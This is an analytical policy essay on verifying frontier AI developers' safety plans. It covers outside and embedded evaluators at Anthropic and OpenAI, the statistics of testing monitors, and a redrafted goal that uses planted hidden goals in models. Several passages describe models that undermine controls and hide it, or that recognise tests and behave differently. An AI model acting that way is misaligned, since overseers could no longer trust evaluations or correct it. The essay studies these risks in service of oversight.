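Ratings can differ a lot depending on what they cover. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a project that covered more than frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. A reader who saw only one of these ratings could get the wrong impression of how Meta compares with its competitors.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader. SaferAI described it as covering 33 indicators in six areas, including developers' research and model cards. The index's Summer 2026 edition judged that even the newer, fuller frameworks had "weak teeth". The index also relies partly on developers' answers to a survey. In the survey for the winter edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025), a developer could skip the whistleblowing section by choosing "Prefer not to answer". Such a refusal is informative, but an outside rater can do little more than report it.

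### When Anthropic must seek an outside review

Reviewers who see private information can go further. Under its policy, Anthropic must get an external review of a Risk Report when two conditions hold:

- The report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research.
- The public version is "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agreed with its conclusions.

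The Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic's oversight body, can also ask for a review at any time, though that review may be private. Anthropic chooses the reviewers with the Trust's approval. The reviewers must have expertise in testing for dangerous abilities, no financial interest in the company, and no family members, partners or housemates who work there.

Reviewers receive a nearly complete report, from which Anthropic may remove only what it must for legal reasons. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on whether the report contains enough information, how sound its reasoning is, where they disagree, and whether the public redactions are reasonable. They can't reveal confidential information, but they can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic behaved during the review.

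These are good terms, but Anthropic largely decides when they apply. A model can cross the threshold if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research. In its public report in August 2026, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version and called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

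METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Who makes the estimate matters a great deal when the result is this close to a threshold.

Anthropic has invited reviews that its policy did not clearly require, and these reviews show what private access adds. When METR (2026) examined the automated research section of the February report, it found that Anthropic had made a factual error by counting a missing survey response as a "no". METR also criticized the argument's adequacy, because it thought the argument overlooked the danger that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based that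 judgment on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

The terms of these voluntary reviews have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it. The company made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but until the review appeared, readers had to trust that the company would not use that right.

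### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The companies that signed that month's White House accord pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

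Six METR researchers have company laptops and desks at Anthropic, and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (Sizov, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it set in advance, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

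The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

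METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers move faster, which is a sensible safety reason as well as a commercial one. METR said that Anthropic could redact any non-public information for this assessment, which is much broader than the categories announced in October. The work began in August, so it may have run under older terms.

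METR was able to disclose that the redactions existed and describe the important ones, so readers won't mistake the public evidence for the full case. But they still have to trust METR's judgement, because they can't examine most of the evidence behind it.

That makes METR's independence important. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

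The objection about authority is harder to answer than the one about closeness. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, apart from free use of its models, and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It could manage financially without Anthropic's goodwill, but it couldn't replace the access, and an evaluator that expects to return next year has some reason to avoid a serious dispute. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, has no power to send its examiners away.

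### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as partners. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

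Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* supports him, stating that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can study some of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour, use a handful of models, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can ask for more access and will publicly report any requests OpenAI refuses.

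Transluce controls what its report says, subject to two restrictions. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction keeps the public from seeing what may be the most important results, because a developer's most capable models are often unreleased. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company.

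Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project in which six people work at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to undermine the company's controls and whether anyone would notice. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential evidence, but can't ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

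Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule helps keep Apollo from publishing an engineer's mistaken remark as fact. But outsiders often learn through conversations that a project has run out of staff or computing power. For example, people familiar with the Superalignment team revealed its shortage of computing power.

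By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) was reporting that OpenAI had narrowed the project. Apollo warned that it might be unable to answer its main questions. Apollo could at least say this publicly, which is far better than a report that lets readers assume the evaluators saw everything they needed.

The other two assignments are different. METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the two organisations have preliminarily agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitors. Goodfire studies how models work internally, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's assignment looked a lot like contract work, and noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

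### Whether anyone checks the dated goals

None of these evaluators has published an assignment to check a developer's progress on dated safety goals. They assess how risky the models are and how well the developer's tests and controls work. Those questions are arguably more urgent, but readers can't learn from the answers whether the developer did the safety work it had scheduled.

Gyges quotes Amodei's pledge that evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", which could be read broadly enough to include Anthropic's roadmap goals. But Anthropic doesn't treat those goals as hard commitments, so it could reasonably leave them out of the evaluators' checks.

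Two parts of Anthropic's policy come closer. A full external review has to cover every section of a Risk Report, so a reviewer could object if Anthropic had left out a missed goal. The company also promises to commission an outside review of its procedures about once a year. That reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had updated the roadmap and kept the old versions online. But the policy limits the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so Anthropic could pass it while making little progress.

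Closing this gap would take little extra work. METR's researchers already have desks at Anthropic and access to its internal tools. They could look at the evidence for each closed goal and publish a verdict of met, missed or unable to tell. For security goals, they could do this without revealing the sensitive details that Anthropic removes from the public roadmap.

### Who pays, selects and can silence the checker

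| Arrangement | Who pays | Who selects the checker | What the company can keep from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance of climate figures | The company | The company | It can't rewrite the assurer's conclusion, but can often choose which figures to submit |
| Validation of a climate target | The company, through a fee | The company decides whether to apply | It can decline to apply |
| Ratings based on public documents | The rater or its funders | The rater selects itself | Anything it hasn't published |
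| External review required by Anthropic's policy | The rules for reviewers don't specify, but bar any financial interest in Anthropic | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | Confidential information |
| METR's 2026 assessment at Anthropic | METR, with free model use from Anthropic | Anthropic | Any non-public information, though METR can disclose that it was redacted |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | Transluce, with computing and equipment from OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |

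Climate assurers have the more obvious financial conflict, because the company they check is also their client, but professional standards and the threat of losing a licence partly offset this. The AI evaluators mostly avoid taking the developer's money, but they have no comparable professional standards or licensing, and the developer controls what they see. An accountant who can't get the evidence for a figure can refuse to give a clean opinion, which investors know how to interpret, whereas there is no agreed consequence when Apollo says its access was too narrow.

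Raters who rely on public documents are the hardest to silence, but they have the least information. A safety plan could use both these outside raters and evaluators inside the company. A public plan with clear dates would give the raters something better to score than a framework, and the evaluators could test the facts that the raters have to take on trust.

### Why some milestones are easier to verify

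An outsider can check fairly easily whether a developer has installed a physical or technical control. If the milestone is "our most capable models run on an isolated network by June", an inspector can visit, examine the equipment and try to connect from outside. Two inspectors would probably reach the same conclusion.

A checker has to establish whether a control is switched on and what it covers, as well as whether it exists. Anthropic had filters against biological weapons in place, but for eleven months contractors were using its models without them. An inspector who only confirmed that the filters existed would have missed this. Records of which traffic passed through the filters would have been more useful than a single visit.

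A milestone based on a test score is harder to verify because the developer may have built the monitor around the test. The checker needs enough examples that the developer hasn't seen. Suppose a plan promises a monitor that catches 95% of sabotage attempts, but the true rate is 90%. On a test of 20 attempts, the monitor would have about a 39% chance of catching at least 19 and appearing to meet the target. On a test of 200, its chance of catching at least 190 falls below 1%. If a plan doesn't give the size of the test, a monitor that falls short of the promised rate could have a substantial chance of passing by luck.

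The hardest milestones to check concern what a model values or intends. There is no agreed way to measure this, so two competent checkers could examine the same model and disagree. A model might behave well because it has the values its developer wanted or because it can tell that someone is testing it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this awareness of testing as one reason that testing only the finished model isn't enough. Evaluators who can examine training and internal use have a better chance of working out which explanation is correct, but they still have to infer the model's values from indirect evidence.

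One claim Apollo is assessing at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear case would disprove this, but finding none would support it only to the extent that the evaluators had looked in the right places. They would also find none if a model had attempted subversion and hidden it well.

A developer can avoid part of this problem by setting a milestone for its methods, such as finding most of the hidden goals that someone has planted in a set of models. Outsiders could verify that result, but goals that emerge by accident in ordinary training might be much harder to find than planted ones.

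## Writing a safety plan in transition-plan form, and whether to require it

Developers can use planted flaws to write an alignment goal that outsiders can check. An outside team can secretly train harmful goals into some models and leave others alone, and the developer can then count how many of the altered models its own tests catch. Anthropic's retired alignment goal already included work of this kind but had no numerical target for it. Rewriting that goal as an entry in a transition plan shows which parts of climate practice suit safety research. It also shows that a developer can meet every deadline in its plan and still finish too late.

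### A redrafted alignment goal

The table's middle column summarises the public version of the goal, which Anthropic last edited in July 2026. The right-hand column is an illustration with invented figures, and Anthropic has not proposed or endorsed it.

| Field | Anthropic's goal | Illustrative redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Make its checks on whether Claude follows the constitution more complete and systematic | Anthropic's alignment tests find dangerous hidden goals in a model before the company relies on it for autonomous research |
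| Measure | No number; "thoroughly red-team our alignment arguments" | Outsiders train 60 models, 30 of them with a hidden goal. By 30 June 2027, testers who don't know which is which find at least 27 and wrongly flag no more than 3 of the others |
| Baseline | "several limited red-teaming exercises" | The score in a first blind round in January 2027, which Anthropic publishes whatever it is |
| Milestones | None before the target date of 1 October 2026 | 18 of 30 by 31 March and 23 of 30 by 15 May, with new models each time |
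| Key assumptions | A warning that interpretability work might take longer than release dates allow | Planted goals resemble goals that arise by accident; models can't reliably tell that they are in a test |
| Dependencies | None listed | An outside team agrees to build the models; Anthropic doesn't move interpretability staff to other work |
| Budget | None given | 15 researchers and 2% of research computing power, with actual figures every quarter |
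| Checker | Anthropic, reporting in system cards or Risk Reports | An outside evaluator, who publishes a verdict of met, missed or unable to tell |
| Revision rule | Anthropic logs changes and keeps the old wording | Anthropic lists every change and the reason for it before the deadline it affects |

Climate plans aim for a simple outcome, less greenhouse gas in the air. The nearest equivalent in Anthropic's goal was a long-term aim that released versions of Claude should rarely commit egregious violations of the constitution in real use. Anthropic could track violations per million conversations as it would track an emissions total. But it limited the aim to violations that Claude itself could detect, so a model that hid its behaviour well would lower the measured rate. The redraft's outcome is narrower and concerns the tests, not the model's values. Anthropic could achieve it and still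 have a misaligned model if the model's flaw was unlike any that outsiders had thought to plant.

A safety plan can copy the requirement in IFRS S2 to state the metric behind a target and what the target covers, but it can't copy the unit. Climate finance adviser Dan Firger notes in ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI should be a top priority for impact investors* that AI has no universally accepted metric equivalent to greenhouse gas emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever company emits it, while a hidden goal may be easy or hard to find depending on who planted it. If two developers each found 27 of 30 hidden goals, readers could compare the results only if both had tested similar models. Even then, luck could affect the results, since tests that catch 80% of hidden goals on average would find at least 27 of 30 about 12% of the time.

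An emissions baseline can stay useful for decades, but a baseline for alignment tests may expire with the next model. Readers can infer little from a score of 15 out of 30 on today's models about a successor that is better at concealing its goals. The developer would therefore have to repeat the baseline for each major model. If the score then fell, the reason might be that the models had become harder to test, not that the tests had got worse.

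Milestones are harder still to set. A steelmaker can work backwards from a furnace's opening date because builders know roughly how long each stage takes, even if a first hydrogen furnace brings surprises. Safety researchers have much less to go on. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how fast to develop AI, treats the productivity of safety research as the central unknown and notes that nobody has measured it in terms of risk. Safety research also has no agreed pathway like those the Science Based Targets initiative uses, so nobody could say whether 18 out of 30 in March is on course for 27 in June. A missed milestone would at least oblige Anthropic to explain what had happened. Adding a few milestones that the company controls, such as having the test models ready by February, would help readers distinguish a research setback from a lack of effort.

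Key assumptions are the part of a transition plan that carries over best to a safety plan, because a developer can write them down whether or not anyone can measure alignment. But outsiders will find it harder to see when a safety plan's assumptions fail. Anyone can look up the price of hydrogen, while often only the developer can see whether its models can tell when they are being tested. A safety plan should therefore commit the developer to reporting new evidence about each assumption.

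For dependencies, the IFRS Foundation suggests disclosing important gaps in skills and how staff can raise concerns with the people in charge. Both would be useful in a safety plan. Anthropic delayed one of its security projects in May 2026 after moving resources to other work, and readers of its alignment goal couldn't tell whether that goal was at risk of delay for the same reason.

A budget is the easiest field to fill in. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) propose that developers disclose every quarter how much computing power they use for safety work, for each stage of training and for running models. Deciding what counts as safety work is harder than classifying a steelmaker's invoice for a hydrogen furnace. Gan notes that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research, and a method for understanding a model's internal workings may also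 help engineers make the model more capable.

In climate reporting, an assurer examines figures that the company has produced. Checking an AI safety plan is a bigger job because outsiders also have to build the test. Otherwise, Anthropic could plant flaws that it already knew how to find.

The revision rule should be stricter than the climate version in IFRS S2, which requires a company to explain revisions to its targets. Zhu argues that readers need a list of changes to see what changed, because a justification only covers why. Of the changes Zhu traced in AI safety frameworks, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. On the strict reading, developers' accounts failed to identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Old versions must also stay online so that readers can check the changelog against them. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework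 has an itemised changelog covering four versions, but Zhu found that the three earlier texts were no longer on the site that had hosted them.

### Why a date is not enough

Emissions cuts are still worth making when they come late. If the steelmaker opens its furnace in 2032 instead of 2030, it emits two more years' worth of carbon dioxide but cuts emissions from then on. A safety result, however, can lose much of its value if it comes late, because the developer needs the result before starting to use a model with a dangerous capability. The basic case for restraint in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, is that developers need enough time at each stage to make the next stage's AI safe.

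Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) says it is plausible "as soon as early 2027" that the company's AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. The roadmap's main security goal is due on 1 July 2027. If the early date proves right, Anthropic could have such a model for several months before it finishes the work that would make the model harder to steal. Early 2027 is an early possibility, not a best guess, so the security work might still be finished first.

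Anthropic expected to finish most of its other goals before that point, including systematic alignment audits. The expectation is still on the page, although the company has retired the goal behind it. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic commits, regardless of what its competitors do, to pursue the relevant roadmap goals once a model crosses the automated research threshold. That commitment is weaker if Anthropic can retire the goals first.

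The alignment goal also had a timing gap. The company promised an audit before the public release of any significantly more capable model, but the official in charge of the policy "can (and usually will)" let staff use a model internally before its audit is complete. Automated research happens inside the company, so an early audit would matter most there.

An invented example shows how much the order of events can depend on chance. Suppose a developer expects a safety result in 7 months and a dangerous capability in 6. The two dates are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), with a standard deviation, or spread, of 3 months for the safety result and 4 months for the capability.

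The safety result comes first if its date minus the capability's date is below zero. This gap averages 7 − 6 = 1 month, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 months, so the safety result has about a 42% chance of coming first. If extra staff brought the expected safety date forward to month 4, that chance would rise to about 66%.

Now suppose the developer goes back to the original figures and publishes month 7 as its target date. There are four possible results:

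| | Safety result comes before the capability | Safety result comes after the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Developer meets its target date | 31% | 19% |
| Developer misses its target date | 11% | 39% |

In 19% of cases, the developer meets its date but the capability arrives first. In another 11%, it misses its date, but this does no harm because the capability arrives even later. Judging the developer only by whether it met its date would therefore give the wrong verdict in 30% of cases.

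A precondition solves this by dropping the date. If the developer promises not to use the capability until it has the safety result, safety always comes first, provided that the developer keeps the promise and the result is sound. But the precondition can delay use of the capability, by about 2.5 months on average. There is no wait in the 42% of cases where the safety result is early, and the wait averages about 4.4 months in the rest. The chance of waiting more than six months is 16%. Moving the expected safety date to month 4 would cut the expected wait to about 1.2 months, so the precondition gives the developer a commercial reason to put more people on safety.

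Earlier dates can't easily achieve the same thing, because to have a 90% chance of getting the safety result first, this developer would need its expected safety date to be slightly before today. In practice, the dates are also unlikely to be independent, since better AI would probably speed up both kinds of research. But a correlation of 0.5 would only change the 42% to 39% and the 66% to 71%.

A fixed delay is a compromise between the two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In the invented example, delaying the capability by six weeks would raise the chance that safety is ready first from 42% to 53%. That is a worthwhile gain, but the developer would still be late nearly half the time.

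Preconditions can cause long delays if safety research goes badly. Gan compares a limit on the monthly risk of catastrophe, which works like a precondition, with rules that fix how a developer divides its computing power. The limit keeps the risk steady but can delay development, while the fixed shares keep the development dates steady but let the risk vary. In Gan's main scenario, the limit delays development by 25 months if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. The scenario uses judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than measurements. Even so, it is hard to imagine a company keeping a promise that delayed it by four years.

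Waiting isn't always safer, either, because the developer's current model stays in use during a delay and carries its own risks. One rule Gan examines slows development by reserving computing power for customers and safety work. If safety research achieved nothing, this rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

A developer may not know when its model has gained a capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers said in 2025 that they couldn't rule out that further testing would show their models had crossed a threshold. A precondition should therefore apply as soon as a developer can no longer rule out that its model has crossed the threshold.

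The redrafted goal needs one more line: "No model that may have crossed the automated research threshold does large-scale autonomous research until the checker confirms that we have met the target." The checker has to make this decision because the pressure that Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky felt to find models below the threshold would be greatest when the precondition was about to stop work.

### Published comparisons between climate and AI

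Few authors have compared climate and AI disclosure directly. Those who have write mostly about how companies report AI risks, and much less about plans that set dates for safety research.

Firger makes the comparison most fully. His firm's March 2026 white paper, *From Carbon to Code*, drew on dozens of interviews with people who built the main climate finance initiatives, including the TCFD. He credits the initiatives' success to sponsorship by financial regulators, a simple message that climate was a business issue, and gradual introduction over a decade. He thinks their failures matter more now. Climate frameworks drifted from financial risk into wider political questions, which helped cause a backlash, and too many overlapping initiatives confused investors. Firger sells advice in this field, and his partner on the paper, the Omidyar Network, has invested in Anthropic.

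His warning about drift is a good argument for keeping a safety plan short. But financial risk is a poor basis for a rule about catastrophes, since a delay in safety research may cost shareholders nothing. A decade is also far too long, as Firger recognises when he says AI needs the same tools on a shorter timetable.

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes climate reporting as a sequence in which companies disclosed inconsistently, researchers measured what they disclosed, standard-setters produced a common framework, and governments made it mandatory. The paper places AI at the start of that sequence and carries out the measurement step by examining public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies. Among the general-purpose AI developers in the sample, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination and only 15% acknowledged misalignment. The sample left out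 several leading developers because they were not publicly listed, and the researchers recorded only whether a company mentioned a risk, not whether it managed it. Still, the small share of these developers that mentioned misalignment is a bad sign for voluntary alignment plans.

Tomei and colleagues draw more on finance and medicine than on climate, but they cite BP's decision after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill to put $5 billion a year into renewable energy as evidence that investor pressure can change a company's strategy. That example is now a warning about the climate record. In February 2025, a month after the paper appeared, BP sharply cut its planned spending on renewables, partly because other investors wanted better returns.

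### The case for requiring plans

One argument is that public deadlines help a company organise itself, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for publishing its roadmap. Anthropic's automated red-teaming project finished early, but nobody can say whether it would have taken longer without a public deadline. A developer can get this benefit by publishing a plan voluntarily, so the argument supports a legal requirement only for developers that wouldn't otherwise publish one.

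Comparing developers depends much more on a requirement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* could score twelve companies side by side because all twelve had published a framework. If every frontier developer had to publish a safety plan with the same fields, readers could see that one had 40 people testing for hidden goals and another had 3, or that one expected to have a safeguard in March while another was two years away from it. A company with the weaker plan would have to defend it to its own staff and customers.

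Plans would also give early warning when safety work falls behind, so outsiders wouldn't have to rely on leaks, as they did with OpenAI's Superalignment team. If the score in the redrafted goal were 10 out of 30 in March, readers would see the problem three months before the target date.

Over several years, these reports would also build a record of how long safety research takes and how often developers' forecasts are right. Gan concludes that with better evidence about the productivity of safety research, a regulator could promise both limited risk and limited delay with much less loss to customers. In Gan's scenario, if the regulator had to allow for productivity about 30% below the assumed level, customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years under the policy it would need. If it could rule out anything below the assumed level, the loss would be about 4%. Almost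 no public data on this productivity exists now, and a few published plans would add some, though not enough to settle the question.

Anthropic says it can't commit to the strongest security measures alone. Williams and Freund reply that, if so, Anthropic's own logic requires it to push harder for regulation. This would be easier to judge if developers listed what their plans depend on from rivals and governments. A developer might write, "We will have protection against theft by governments by 2029 if our two closest competitors commit to the same by June 2027." Competitors could accept or refuse, legislators would know what to ask for, and readers could see in June 2027 whether the condition had been met. A developer might name conditions it expected to fail and use them as a permanent excuse. Requiring it to say what it would do if those conditions weren't met would help.

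### Objections and replies

Williams and Freund's objection that Anthropic sets and grades its own goals would also apply to a plan required by law. The requirement could make the problem worse, since developers would have a strong incentive to promise work they had nearly finished.

The best reply, though it only partly answers the objection, is to make developers publish two figures for each goal, one for what they plan to achieve and one for what they think the next model requires. If a developer thought 29 out of 30 was necessary but planned to reach only 20, anyone could see the gap. Anthropic already does something similar when it separates its own commitments from its recommendations for the industry. But a developer could avoid embarrassment by lowering both figures, and without an agreed benchmark, outsiders would struggle to prove it had done so.

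Plans might also give false comfort. Saeri and colleagues note that a company can disclose a risk as "symbolic compliance" without managing it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a related argument by the governance researcher Jonas Schuett that the high cost of pausing development gives companies strong incentives to comply superficially. He recommends internal audit. Defenders of plans can answer that vague promises already give false comfort, and that the public can at least see when a company misses a dated goal. That is true as long as somebody checks, which is more likely with frontier developers than it was with most of the companies that missed their 2020 climate targets.

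Developers also worry about exposing secrets, which is why Anthropic redacts its own roadmap. Tomei and colleagues respond with the example of drug companies, which keep the details of their products private but disclose how they run clinical trials, when they expect to reach regulatory milestones and how uncertain the science is. Investors still fund these companies heavily.

The comparison with drug trials works well for commercial secrets, although patents protect drug companies in a way that may not help an AI developer whose advantage lies in unpublished methods. It works badly for security, because news that a drug trial is six months late doesn't help an attacker, but news that a developer won't finish protecting its model weights until July could. Developers should give a regulator their security milestones in full and publish a much shorter version. Results on planted goals reveal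 less, as long as the developer keeps the details of its tests private.

Karnofsky worries that commitments distort research by tying safety staff to outdated promises. Measurable targets can distort it in another way. A team with a target of 27 out of 30 has a reason to become very good at finding planted goals, even if goals that arise by accident turn out to look quite different.

A plan can reduce both problems by matching the type of goal to the type of work. For mature methods, a developer can promise a result. For exploratory research, it can commit staff and computing power, then report what it found, including failures. The developer should also be free to drop a goal that no longer makes sense if it publicly explains why. A law that penalised every missed milestone would remove this flexibility, so Karnofsky's objection is a much stronger argument against rigid rules than against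 disclosure.

The last objection is that none of this would slow a race. Publishing a plan doesn't solve the collective-action problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping its old promise, and Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real. Gan cites estimates by the AI Futures Project that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. On those figures, a leader could probably keep its lead through the 2.5-month wait in the invented example, but it would lose that lead during a 52-month wait.

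Supporters can fairly reply that following a disclosure rule takes too little time to put a developer behind, and that governments need this information before they can design stronger rules. But most of the objection still holds, because a plan without preconditions leaves a developer free to miss its safety goals and keep developing. People who think the race itself is the main danger should regard safety plans as preparation for limits on development.

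### Voluntary, comply-or-explain and mandatory versions

Voluntary plans are quick to start and easy to change, and they can become models for law. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* credits Karnofsky with arguing that voluntary if-then commitments could act as prototypes for regulation. Williams and Freund say that safety frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Roadmaps could also become a basis for law if other developers copied Anthropic's.

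However, companies have a mixed record of keeping voluntary promises. METR found that some had not published the safety frameworks they had promised. Voluntary plans would probably come first from the developers with the most safety work to show, and the least careful developers might never publish one. A developer can also stop publishing when its management or finances change.

A comply-or-explain rule would suit a company with an unusual business, but every AI developer could use it to avoid publishing a safety plan by saying, with some truth, that alignment research is too uncertain to schedule. A stricter version would require a developer without a plan to publish its safety budget and recent results, and to give a date by which it expected to set goals. The FCA dropped a similar date requirement from its climate rules, so an AI regulator would have to resist the same pressure to drop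 it.

The case for mandatory plans is more advanced in climate policy. WWF-UK's *Disclose to Decarbonise* (2024) argued that governments should require companies to develop transition plans as well as disclose them, now that the Transition Plan Taskforce and others had produced usable frameworks. AI has no comparable framework. A law that fixed the measures today might lock in planted-goal tests just before researchers discovered that they didn't work. Legislation is also slow, so a test that was sensible when legislators wrote it could be useless by the time the law took effect. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes AI and political institutions as moving at completely different speeds.

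These are reasons not to write the measures into law, but the law could still require disclosure. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that developers have a duty of care to document their safety practices and disclose them for independent scrutiny, because competition encourages them to cut corners and outsiders can't tell whether their safety claims are true. A legislature could apply the same reasoning to planned work by specifying which fields a plan must include and letting each developer choose its own measures.

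A narrow reporting mandate looks better than comply or explain for the few companies at the frontier. For each safeguard that a developer says it will need at the next capability threshold, it would report when it expects to have the safeguard, how many people and how much computing power it has assigned to the work, what the latest test found and what has changed since the last report. The developer would face penalties for hiding a missed date or lying about progress, but not for missing a date in good faith. The public would see the test results, resources and changes, while the most sensitive dates could go only to the regulator.

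The EU would need to change little to ask developers when each safeguard will be ready, since those that follow its code of practice already give the regulator their capability forecasts and the safeguards they will need. A developer that expected a dangerous capability in March and the safeguard in July would then have to say what it intended to do in between.
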